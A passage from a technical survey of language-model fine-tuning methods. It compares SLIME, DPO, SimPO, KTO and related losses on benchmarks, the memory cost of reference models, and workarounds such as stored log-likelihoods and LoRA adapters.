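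where $\mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$. The first term is an SFT loss with a weight of 0.1. The middle term puts a soft floor under each token of the rejected output. With their settings, it adds about 0.01 to the loss for a token with probability 0.5 and 2.1 for one with probability 0.01. It therefore trains the model to imitate a rejected token that has become too unlikely, which protects grammar and correct steps that appear in bad answers. The last term separates the two outputs and becomes exactly zero when $\Delta$ reaches 1.5.

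Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score out of 10, then the Arena-Hard win rate in percent.

| Training | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5 | 5.40 / 32.1 | 4.71 / 7.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.15 / 11.8 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 |
| SFT, then SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7 | 5.93 / 39.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

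SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score on all three models, but on Arena-Hard its results were close to DPO's. SimPO sometimes scored below the SFT model, most clearly with Gemma on Arena-Hard. But Afanasyev and Iov set SimPO's margin to 0.2, below the 0.5 to 1.5 that its designers recommend, so poor tuning may partly explain these low scores.

Removing the SFT term from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any term. Removing the floor instead lowered it to 5.74. Imitating the preferred output seems to be the most important substitute for the reference model, as in ORPO. But neither term covers outputs outside the data, so SLIME has no full replacement for a KL penalty.

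### The cost of a second model

A frozen copy of a model with 8 billion parameters adds 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the copy adds 140 GB, or 70 GB at one byte per parameter.

The share of memory saved by dropping the reference model depends on what else is in memory. In a common set-up for training every parameter, the weights, gradients and optimiser's records take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. The reference model raises this to 144 GB, so dropping it saves 11%. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO implementation and took about 20% less time to run. SimPO is faster because, like ORPO, it calculates only two log-likelihoods for each pair, while DPO calculates two more with the reference model.

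A developer can use the reference model in the loss without keeping it in memory during training. If the outputs are fixed, their probabilities under the frozen model never change, so the developer can compute each output's log-likelihood once, store it and unload the reference model before training. For 100,000 outputs, the stored numbers take up less than half a megabyte. Hugging Face offers this option for KTO, and Meng and colleagues note that it would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO. Memory is therefore a weak reason to choose SimPO over DPO on a fixed dataset.

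KTO complicates storage because $z_0$ requires a second reference log-likelihood for each prompt, using the output of a neighbouring example in the batch. If example 1 is next to example 2, the developer stores the reference log-likelihood of output 2 after prompt 1. If shuffling then puts example 7 next to example 1, training needs the log-likelihood of output 7 after prompt 1 instead. Storing every combination for 10,000 examples would take almost 100 million numbers.

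Hugging Face avoids this by keeping the examples in a fixed order, so each prompt always has the same mismatched output. The developer should therefore mix good and bad examples before training. BCO doesn't have this problem because its threshold uses only the implied rewards of the matched outputs.

PMPO's exact KL term takes much more storage, because it requires the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, one 200-token output takes 51 MB, and 10,000 outputs take 512 GB. The developer can instead run SFT on samples from the reference model, which gives the same gradient on average but with more noise.

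Storing log-likelihoods in advance is also impossible when the model trains on fresh samples, because the outputs don't exist yet. It doesn't work if the reference model changes during training either. Hugging Face's KTO implementation has an option to update the reference model, every 512 steps by default, by mixing 60% of the current policy with 40% of the previous reference model. The library does not allow this option together with stored log-likelihoods.

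Adapters also solve the memory problem in these cases, provided the reference model stays fixed. LoRA, a widely used method, keeps the original weights frozen. It represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

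Switching the adapter off gives back the starting model, which can serve as the reference. One set of full weights is therefore enough, although the reference calculations still take time. If the adapter already contains the results of SFT, switching it off gives the model from before SFT, so the developer must first merge the adapter into the main weights or keep a frozen copy of it. Szep and colleagues say that training so few weights reduces the risk of forgetting, so an adapter can also partly replace a KL penalty.

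### The methods compared

In the table below, "zero", "stop" and "hold" are the three jobs of a reference model. "Avoidable" means that either stored log-likelihoods or a switched-off adapter can replace the second model. "Adapter only" means that only a switched-off adapter can, because storing the values is impractical. For NFT and TOPR, the old policy sets the zero and makes the push fade.

| Method | Data | Jobs of the reference model | Second model in memory | What does the work instead |
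|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | good outputs | none | no | the demonstrations set the target |
| Rejection fine-tuning | the model's own good outputs | none | no | as in SFT |
| Importance-weighted SFT | good outputs | zero | avoidable | – |
| Unlikelihood training | bad outputs, usually with good ones | none | no | the penalty fades with the token's probability |
| Control tokens | good and bad outputs | none (hold in Quark) | no (adapter only in Quark) | one target for each label |
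| DPO, IPO | pairs | zero, stop | avoidable | – |
| HyPO | pairs | zero, stop, unless it favours the rejected output | avoidable | a zero log-ratio on the other pairs |
| ORPO | pairs | none | no | SFT on the preferred output |
| SimPO | pairs | none | no | division by length, margin, low learning rate |
| REFA | sets of rated outputs | none | no | division by length, penalty on early endings |
| SLIME | pairs | none | no | SFT term, floor on rejected tokens, cut-off |
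| KTO | good and bad outputs | zero, stop | avoidable, with fixed batches | – |
| BCO | good and bad outputs | zero, stop | avoidable | – |
| PMPO | good outputs, bad outputs or both | hold, needed for bad outputs | adapter only | SFT on reference samples |
| NPO | bad outputs | zero, stop | avoidable | retain data for holding |
| SimNPO | bad outputs | none | no | average token probability, retain data |
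| Negative self-distillation | prompts only | zero, hold | adapter only | – |
| NFT | the model's own labelled answers | none | no | old policy's stored probabilities, success rate |
| GRPO | the model's own labelled answers | hold, if it has a KL penalty | adapter only, with the penalty | clipping against the old policy |
| Wrong-only reinforcement learning | fresh wrong answers | none | no | wrong answers become rarer in the samples |
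| TOPR | stored labelled answers | none | no | old policy's stored probabilities |
| AsymRE | stored labelled answers | none | no | a baseline below the average reward |
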